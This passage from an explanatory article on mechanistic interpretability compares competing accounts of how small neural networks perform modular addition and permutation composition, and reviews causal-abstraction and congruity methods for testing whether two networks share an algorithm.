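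They then trained 703 networks of each of the four types and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. For a neuron with equal phases, this pair has $a = b$. In the two kinds of transformer, most neurons peaked at or near such pairs. The researchers compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.02 to 0.03 between the transformers with constant and ordinary attention, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of these and the concatenating networks.

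To tell the shapes apart in deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted the loops and enclosed spaces in each layer's shape. A disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two. Over 100 seeds for each depth, both kinds of transformer usually began with a disc and moved towards a circle in later layers. The concatenating networks went from a torus to a circle. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice", and that this removes the supposed counterexample to universality.

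### How far the disc settles the matter

The results are strong evidence against one version of the Clock, in which attention does the multiplication and passes on a finished sum. They are weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the neurons do part of the multiplication. McCracken and colleagues fitted single waves to the neurons' inputs, before ReLU, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the neurons' activations, after ReLU. ReLU can turn single waves into products of waves, so both fits can be right. In a shorter paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves write that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and outputs.

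A shared disc also doesn't explain the differences in output. If a network with one layer of ReLU neurons worked only from an exact disc, without added constants, its scores would shrink in proportion to the distance from the centre, so it would have the Pizza's weakness for opposite inputs. Yet when Zhong and colleagues reduced their ordinary-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs. Something other than the disc must contribute, such as the constants or the remaining 1% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a Clock-like term in a few first-layer neurons of ordinary-attention networks, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test doesn't settle the question, because it measured whether the answers stayed correct and not whether the pattern of scores was preserved.

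The older measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, still separate transformers with constant attention from those with ordinary attention on average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and answers, and found a discrepancy of 0.775 between the two kinds. For distance irrelevance it was 0.208. The ranges overlapped, so neither measure could classify every network, which suggests a continuum more than two distinct kinds. Both kinds of transformer also differed greatly in gradient symmetricity from the networks that only add their embeddings, although all three form discs. Networks that all form discs can still have different gradients, because a disc describes the points that real inputs produce, while a gradient describes what would happen if an embedding moved.

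Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc by adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth. But the projection can't be reversed, because it sends some input pairs that are distinct on the torus to the same point on the disc. The family is also very broad, since any network that places its inputs on circles and then applies a linear map produces a projection of the torus by definition. The near-equal phases in transformers are therefore more informative than the fact that their discs are projections. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hypothesise that all these networks compute the same map from torus to circle by different routes. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that concatenating the inputs gave "radically different" behaviour.

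As with insertion sort and merge sort, the verdict depends on what a description of the algorithm includes:

| What the description covers | Published Clock and Pizza | Adding and concatenating networks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| Combining a few frequencies to single out the answer | Same | Same |
| Shape of the inputs to first-layer neurons | Same (disc) | Different (disc and torus) |
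| Response to small changes in the embeddings | Different | Different |
| Effect of the distance between inputs on the right answer's score | Different | Different |

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem belongs in the second row. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that the lower-level mechanisms differ. They call it an algorithm but place it at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. It does rule out some networks, such as one that memorises all the sums. But they say that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their flexible definition of an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets adds little once we know that the neurons are sinusoidal. The stronger evidence is that the neurons fit single waves and that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically.

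The abstract template is useful for transferring an explanation from one network to another because it implies that each network should contain a few frequencies and groups of neurons devoted to them. It isn't enough to predict which sums a damaged or noisy network would get wrong. That requires knowing whether the scores weaken when the inputs are far apart, and the published Clock and Pizza algorithms still differ in this respect.

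## Comparing algorithms for combining permutations

A permutation rearranges objects, and combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. Let $b$ swap the objects in the first two places and $a$ swap those in the last two. Starting from ABC, $b$ gives BAC, and $a$ then turns this into BCA. In the opposite order, the result is CAB. By convention, $ab$ means $b$ first and then $a$, so $ab$ turns ABC into BCA.

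Small networks can learn to combine permutations from examples, just as they learn modular addition. Two teams analyzed networks of the same design, trained on the same task, and reported different algorithms. Either the networks had learned different algorithms or the teams had described the same one in different ways.

### Groups, cosets and irreps

The permutations of $n$ objects form a group called $S_n$. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. When we combine several members, the result doesn't depend on where we put the brackets. One member, the identity, leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. $S_3$ has 6 members and $S_5$ has 120. The numbers modulo $p$ also form a group under addition.

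A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. We can build any permutation from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. The even permutations form a subgroup, because combining two of them gives another. The permutations that don't move the object in third place also form a subgroup.

Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets of a subgroup divide the group into blocks of equal size. The even permutations form a subgroup with two cosets, the even permutations and the odd permutations. For the subgroup that leaves the third object in place, each left coset contains the permutations that move this object to a given place, and each right coset contains the permutations that fill the third place from a given place.

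An irrep assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each member $g$ of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining members, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. It is irreducible because no change of coordinates splits all the matrices into smaller blocks. $S_3$ has three irreps:

- The trivial irrep assigns 1 to everything.
- The sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.
- The third treats the objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each swap is a reflection, and moving all three objects round is a rotation by 120°, so the matrices are 2 × 2.

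$S_5$ has seven irreps: the trivial and sign irreps, two with 4 × 4 matrices, two with 5 × 5 and one with 6 × 6. The "standard" 4 × 4 irrep extends the triangle to five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. Multiplying it by the sign gives the other 4 × 4 irrep, "standard-sign".

### The trace algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine members of any finite group in three steps:

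1. Turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply the matrices to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by a trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

For the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle irrep, the identity has trace $2$, a reflection has trace $0$, and a 120° rotation has trace $-1$, so the right answer scores at least 2 higher than any wrong one. The sign irrep alone can only separate even answers from odd ones. A network can use several irreps and add their scores. For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the same score as in the Clock algorithm.

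The main network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and learned to combine permutations in $S_5$. It used two irreps, sign and standard. A weighted sum of their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs, and replacing the outputs with this sum reduced the test loss by 70%. Seven neurons dealt with the sign irrep, 119 with the standard irrep, and two were never active. Chughtai and colleagues then removed parts of the computation:

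| Part removed | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000002 |
| Sign part of $\rho(ab)$, from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Standard part of $\rho(ab)$, from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Sign trace, from the outputs | 0.0006 |
| Standard trace, from the outputs | 7.23 |
| Both traces, from the outputs | 7.60 |

Giving all 120 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.79, so without the standard irrep the network did worse than guessing.

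The evidence is weakest for the second step. The product $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, while $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ accounted for 77%. Removing the terms in $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ from the activations did not change the loss, so the network's performance depended on the product. But Chughtai and colleagues only worked out how ReLU neurons could do the multiplication for irreps that represent each group member by a single number, such as the sign.

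### Seven groups and fifty seeds

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, $S_5$, $S_6$, and the even permutations of five objects. On each group, they trained a network like the main one and a transformer, using four seeds for each, for a total of 56 networks.

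On average, the irreps that each network used explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights. Removing the terms the algorithm predicted raised the average loss to almost 6 or more in every case. However, the algorithm did not fit the transformers trained on addition modulo 118 cleanly, since keeping only the predicted terms raised their average loss from nearly zero to 0.26.

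They also trained 50 networks on $S_5$ that differed only in seed. Most used two irreps, usually sign and standard, but some used more. Standard-sign and the two 5 × 5 irreps appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 irrep never appeared. The networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, but did not learn the others strictly in order of size. Across the groups, transformers used fewer irreps than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters.

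Chughtai and colleagues count irreps as the features in this task, so they read the shared three-step algorithm as support for weak universality and the variation in irreps as evidence against strong universality. The support for weak universality depends on exactly how the neurons multiply, because the networks might share irreps without sharing a method. The evidence against strong universality requires only that different seeds use different irreps.

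### Circuits built from cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. They examined each neuron's input to ReLU, which is a sum $L(a) + R(b)$ of one number for each of the two permutations. Each number took only a few distinct values, and permutations in the same coset of some subgroup had the same value.

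To measure this for a function $f$ and a subgroup $H$, they compared the variance within the cosets with the overall variance:

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH}\text{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\text{Var}[f]}.$$

A score of 0 means that $f$ is constant on every coset. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups and $S_6$ has 1,455, so the team could search them all for the best fit. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the great majority of those scored below $10^{-6}$.

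The simplest neurons use the even permutations. One of them has $L(a) = 1$ if $a$ is even and −1 if $a$ is odd, and $R(b)$ has the opposite signs:

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $L(a) + R(b)$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

If the neuron is active, $ab$ must be odd. If it is inactive, $ab$ could be even or odd, because ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active only in the −2 case, so the two neurons together distinguish even from odd. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign.

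Other neurons track a single object. In Stander and colleagues' example, a neuron tests whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The five places are assigned the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. $L(a)$ is the value of the place from which $a$ fills place 1, and $R(b)$ is minus the value of the place to which $b$ moves the object. If $b$ moves the object to place 2 and $a$ moves it from there to place 1, $L(a) + R(b)$ is $2 - 2 = 0$. If the two places don't match, the sum isn't zero. As with the sign, the neuron misses negative sums, so other neurons have to cover them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify any permutation in $S_5$.

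### Why the same neurons fit both accounts

A coset neuron of this kind also passes the test for an irrep. $R(b)$ depends only on where $b$ moves one object, so it is a weighted sum of entries in the matrix that reorders five objects. That matrix combines the trivial and standard irreps. Since the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero, the trivial part is zero and only the standard irrep remains. Researchers studying the same neuron can therefore find the standard irrep by analysing its weights in terms of irreps, or five distinct values by sorting its inputs by coset.

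The outputs also fit both algorithms. In the standard irrep, the trace of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1, so the trace score of an answer $c$ is the number of objects that $c$ puts in the same place as $ab$ does, minus 1. A network could produce these scores by multiplying matrices or by counting how many coset tests $c$ and $ab$ both pass. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces, so a strong correlation between the outputs and the trace can't show that the network multiplies matrices.

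They also argue that the accounts are not equivalent. The trace algorithm does not explain why neurons take only a few distinct values. Except for the sign irrep, they could not find the stored matrices or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Some networks used the same subgroup with different irreps, which the trace account would treat as different circuits.

To test the coset account causally, they intervened on the 128 $S_5$ networks:

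| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of $L$ only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the signs of $L$ and $R$ | 100% | 0.000002 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $3.7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

Reversing one sign stops matching places from cancelling, while reversing both leaves the zeros where they were. The absolute value keeps the negative sums that ReLU discards, which explains why the loss fell. These results fit the coset account well, and the fall in loss is hard to predict from the trace algorithm. But in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes to a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. So although failing these tests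 could have refuted the coset account, passing them is weaker evidence that it is right.

### How the neurons eliminate wrong answers

The coset account is also incomplete. Many choices of values make matching places cancel, but not all of them would give a working network. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks the neurons for one irrep share a single set of values, and they explained how these neurons combine.

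Three objects and nine neurons are enough to show the method. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1. There is one neuron for each object and each place where it might end up. The neuron takes the value of the place from which $a$ fills that final place, subtracts the value of the place where $b$ puts the object, and applies ReLU. For the permutations $a$ and $b$ at the start of the section, the activations are:

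| Object | Final place 1 | Final place 2 | Final place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An active neuron proves that the object does not end up in that place. It therefore subtracts its activation from the score of every answer that puts the object there. The answer CAB, for example, loses 2 because it puts C in place 1:

| Answer | Objects in the right place | Trace score | Score from the nine neurons |
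|---|---|---|---|
| BCA (correct) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| ABC | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| CAB | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's score is never reduced, but every wrong answer's is. The inputs to a wrong answer's three neurons sum to zero before ReLU, because each place's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the three inputs aren't all zero, at least one must therefore be positive. The resulting scores resemble the traces but don't equal them, and no neuron multiplies two matrices.

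Wu and colleagues state this in terms of irreps. The matrices of the triangle irrep only move the triangle's corners onto one another, and they call any set of vectors with this property a $\rho$-set. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the $\rho$-set and $d$ a fixed direction, the score of $c$ is

$$-\sum_{u,u'\in\mathcal{B}} u^\top\rho(c)\,u'\;\text{ReLU}\big[u^\top\rho(a)\,d - d^\top\rho(b)\,u'\big].$$

The values of the places are the corners' positions along $d$. This formula gives the scores in the table, apart from scaling and a constant added to every answer.

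Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it comes from a single irrep and is constant on cosets. The two earlier teams had therefore each found a real property of the neurons, but not the full method.

The new account also explains why networks across the 50 seeds learned the standard irrep much more often than the standard-sign irrep, even though both have 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard irrep has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons. The smallest for standard-sign has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100. Unlike matrix size, the size of the smallest $\rho$-set correctly ranks the irreps by how often networks learned them.

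### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues checked their explanation with a compact proof, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general way to score how accurate and simple an explanation is. For these networks the proof works as follows:

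1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs could reduce this lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the real network can reduce the lead by at most 3, the real network is right. If the limit is 6, the proof doesn't establish whether the network is right on that pair.

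The explanation reduces the work in the second step. In the example with three objects, the six scores are always 0, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2. The permutations we combine only affect which answer gets which score, so we can find the lead for every pair of inputs by computing it for one.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed 100% accuracy. The compact proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, because it had to assume the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify.

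On inspection, 45 of the networks did not follow the explanation. In some, the neurons for one irrep did not all use the same direction $d$, so the inputs for a wrong answer no longer had to add up to zero. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and may approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as Yip and colleagues found that networks trained on modular addition do. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

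A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since the calculation may underestimate the network's accuracy. Still, the attempt to prove accuracy revealed that many of the 100 networks combined their neurons differently. Both earlier accounts would have put all 100 in the same class, because every network had neurons that came from single irreps and were constant on cosets.

### Which irreps a network learns

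*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why neurons specialise in single irreps. It studies networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. Using an approximation of the early stage of training, when the outputs are small, it proves that for any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with one irrep (and its complex conjugate, if different).

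They also prove that the matrix describing each neuron's weights has rank one, meaning it is the product of a column and a row. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Group Composition* that this is essentially what Wu and colleagues found. But the rank-one condition is looser, because any two vectors give a matrix of rank one, whereas a $\rho$-set allows only a few. The theorem therefore supports the irrep half of the account more directly than the coset half.

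It is still hard to predict which irreps a network will learn. In He and colleagues' experiments on $S_4$, neurons learned irreps with larger matrices more often, because random starting weights contain more of them. Marchetti and colleagues instead start with weights near zero and find that networks learn irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. With ordinary encodings of the triangle's symmetries, networks learned the sign irrep before the 2 × 2 one, and the gap grew as they had to combine more symmetries at once.

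Neither result accounts for the 50 seeds, in which the largest irrep never appeared. Those networks used ReLU and a penalty on large weights, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the irreps in a whole network instead of those learned by single neurons. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding the probability of learning each irrep as an open problem. Solving it would make the variation between seeds predictable, though strong universality would still be false.

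### Two algorithms or two descriptions

Networks that combine permutations can also differ in the steps they use. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to combine sequences of 100 permutations from $S_3$ or $S_5$, and found two methods. Some models combined neighbouring permutations, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four, and so on through the layers. Others first computed whether the final permutation was even or odd, then computed the rest of the result by a similar process of grouping.

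These differences showed up in several independent tests. In the second kind of model, a linear classifier could read from fairly early layers whether the result was even or odd (its parity), and some attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations. In the first kind, parity was readable only in the last layer or not at all. On sequences longer than those in training, the second kind still got parity right at lengths where it had started to get the full answer wrong. The first kind started to get both wrong at the same length, but was usually more accurate on long sequences. Some models learned different methods even though they differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues caution that a model could pass these tests without following either method exactly.

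In the dispute over irreps and cosets, both descriptions fitted the same neurons. A researcher with two networks and two explanations can check for this by testing each explanation on each network. If both explanations fit both networks, the disagreement may lie in the descriptions, but if each fits only one, the networks probably differ. The dispute was also partly about the algorithm, because multiplying matrices and eliminating wrong answers are different procedures, and only closer analysis showed which one many of the networks used.

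Describing different computations in the same terms can also make them look more alike than they are. McCracken and colleagues argue that their approximate cosets establish universality between modular addition and permutations, because Stander and colleagues found cosets in networks trained to combine permutations. But the networks that Wu and colleagues examined all had coset neurons, and those neurons did not always combine in the same way.

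## Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

The disputes over addition and permutations arose because several descriptions fitted the same networks. Causal abstraction tests a description more strictly, by changing a value inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory behind this method. Researchers can use the method to compare two networks by proposing an algorithm and testing it on both. A newer method tests whether two networks share an algorithm without requiring researchers to propose one.

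### Swapping values between inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on (4, 5, 6) and note that $S = 9$.
2. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3), but replace $S$, which would be 3, with 9. The answer changes from 6 to $9 + 3 = 12$.
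3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at the place that supposedly holds $S$. Then run it on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activations in that place.
4. Check whether the network outputs 12.

One swap proves little. The network would also output 12 if that place held $y + z$, because $1 + 11 = 12$, or $x + z$, because $10 + 2 = 12$. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, the three hypotheses predict 13, 16 and 15. The hypothesis has to predict the output for every pair of inputs, but researchers usually test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

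$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\{N_s(b) = A_s(b)\}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of input pairs, and $A_s(b)$ is the algorithm's answer for input $b$ when one of its intermediate values is taken from its run on input $s$. $N_s(b)$ is the network's output after the matching swap. This swap test is stronger than training a classifier to read $x + y$ from the activations, because the network might hold that information without using it.

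Often no group of neurons holds $S$ on its own. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of a layer's activations, adjusting it until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this search on a GPT-2 small they had trained to add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could find and swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. Between those layers, $x + y$ fitted better than $x + z` or `y + z$, perhaps because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and has no access to $z$ when it processes $y$. But $x + y$ fitted only partly, and the researchers suggest that the network handles different inputs in different ways.

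An "algorithm" that adds all three numbers in one step fitted perfectly at every layer, even where the numbers were still separate. A swap that carries over everything about the second input always produces the second input's total, so this algorithm is easy to fit. Two networks could both fit it perfectly and still add the numbers in different orders.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Allowing more than a rotation makes the test easier to pass. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with two pairs of objects. The task is to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The natural algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does, and answers yes if $B_1 = B_2$.

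Their example circuit instead computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer, $D_2$, from all four objects. The output copies $D_2$ and ignores $D_1$. Nothing in the circuit checks the second pair alone, but we can still define $B_2$ as whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$.

Suppose only the first pair matches, so $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$. The definition correctly gives $B_2 = 0$. To change $B_1$ to 0 while keeping $B_2$ at 0, we must set $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to 1. The circuit then answers yes, as the natural algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, although changing $D_1$ alone would not have changed the output.

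*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's values can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer responds differently to every input and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations and looks up the values the algorithm would have computed. When those values are swapped, it picks activations that lead to the required output.

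Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. On the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the two names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In Pythia-410M, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

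One reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. The nonlinear maps failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, but they worked on new sentences with familiar names. The requirement therefore helps only if the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

Geiger and colleagues offer two further replies. First, even a complicated map shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's values, which is much of what we want from a causal explanation. Second, predicting behaviour on new inputs requires a map that fits how the network works, which may justify using only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that linear maps make sense where there is reason to think the network encodes the values linearly, but they know of no general principle for choosing how complex a map should be.

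The reply about control is not enough for comparing networks, because if every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, algorithmic universality is no different from functional universality. A useful comparison needs a restricted map, new kinds of test input, and a network with random weights as a baseline.

### Many explanations of one network

Even without such flexible maps, several explanations can fit one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several natural algorithms compute XOR, such as "either input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

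The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logic gates, such as AND and OR, to the neurons of each circuit. On average, 535.8 assignments per circuit fitted the activations, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed and searched for groups of neurons that passed the swapping test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

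These counts overstate how many algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two explanations. All 159 matches belong to two algorithms. The 45,543 assignments only had to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce, which is a weaker test than swapping. Still, two different algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly in a network with six hidden neurons.

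As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

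A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, was too big to search completely. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation. Real language models may have fewer explanations relative to their size, since they learn many tasks at once, but nobody has shown this.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations of a network may be harmless if each helps to predict or control it. Multiple explanations cause more trouble when comparing networks. If one researcher finds the first XOR algorithm in network A and another finds the second in network B, the networks may still be identical, because each could contain both algorithms.

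### Comparing families of networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to this problem by comparing families of networks instead of single explanations. Their principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list every such network, so they make variants of the two they want to compare:

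1. Find parts of each network that don't matter for the task.
2. Alter those parts in different ways to produce variants. Each variant should still follow the original algorithm, since the parts that matter are unchanged.
3. Draw two variants of the first network, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, and one of the second, $h_2$. Check whether the representations of $h_1$ are at least as close to those of $h_1^*$ as to those of $h_2$.
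4. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, and repeat with many draws.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of draws in which a variant is closer to its own relative, or equally close, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|.$$

If the distances carry no information about which network a variant came from, each share should be about a half, and congruity is 1. If a variant is always closer to its relative, congruity is 0.

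| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the score. Suppose the first network's variants lie close together at the centre of a triangle, and the second network's variants lie at its corners. Each variant at the centre is closest to the others there, so $p_1 = 1$. But each variant at a corner is closer to the centre than to the other corners, so $p_2 = 0$. Congruity is 1, although the two families are clearly distinct. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal such cases.

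### Sorting, counting and finding the indirect object

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates by comparing or counting.

For example, one sorting method checks whether odd and even numbers alternate in the sorted list. The list 3, 1, 2, 2 becomes 1, 2, 2, 3, which fails because two even numbers are next to each other. One counting method replaces each number with how many numbers in the list are smaller. The same list becomes 3, 0, 1, 1, and the repeated 1 shows that the list contains a duplicate.

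The researchers turned each algorithm into a transformer with hand-set weights, then trained 100 networks to imitate it. The training built on an idea from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which is to train a network until swapping its internal activations has the effects expected under a chosen algorithm. The 600 networks had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all were at least 96% accurate.

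Networks that followed the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. It therefore distinguished sorting from counting, and also distinguished the sorting methods from one another. If the 0.43 includes each method's comparison with itself, which should score close to 1, the average between different sorting methods was only about 0.24.

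This test favours the method, because Sun and Toneva trained each family to copy the internal values of one transformer. Networks that learn the same algorithm independently may be less alike.

For the second test, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on the indirect-object task. They made ten variants of each by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared the variants' representations of 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

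Sun and Toneva say this agrees with earlier studies, which they read as showing that the two families use different circuits. But Tigges and colleagues had also found the main steps of GPT-2's circuit in Pythia, so the families may share an algorithm at a coarser level. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their representations differ even if they follow the same steps. A better control would compare models that share training data but use different algorithms, or models that share an algorithm but differ in training data. Two pairs also did not fit the pattern. Pythia-160M had unusually high congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and the cause is unclear.

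A third experiment suggests that scores from different tasks are hard to compare. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens, higher than the average among the sorting methods. It was higher still for tokens that depend mainly on grammar, such as full stops and closing brackets. A score near 0.5 could therefore indicate a partly shared algorithm in one experiment but only the background level in another.

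### What congruity depends on

Congruity still depends on knowing which parts of a network matter. Sun and Toneva note that this is easier than finding a complete circuit, because researchers only need to find some parts they can safely alter, which patching can do quickly. But if two heads duplicate each other, testing parts one at a time can make both look unimportant. A variant that alters both could then follow a different algorithm or fail at the task.

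The distance between representations is another choice. Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear map can turn each network's activations into the other's. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain the activations of all layers, their formal definition is

$$d = \max\Big(\min_{\lVert A\rVert \le 1}\lVert AH_1 - H_2\rVert,\ \min_{\lVert B\rVert \le 1}\lVert H_1 - BH_2\rVert\Big).$$

The limits on $A$ and $B$ mean that neither map can stretch the activations, so two networks that hold the same values along differently shaped curves could seem far apart even if they follow the same steps. A more flexible distance would match more of these networks, but like the flexible maps Sutter and colleagues studied, it could also match networks that have little in common.

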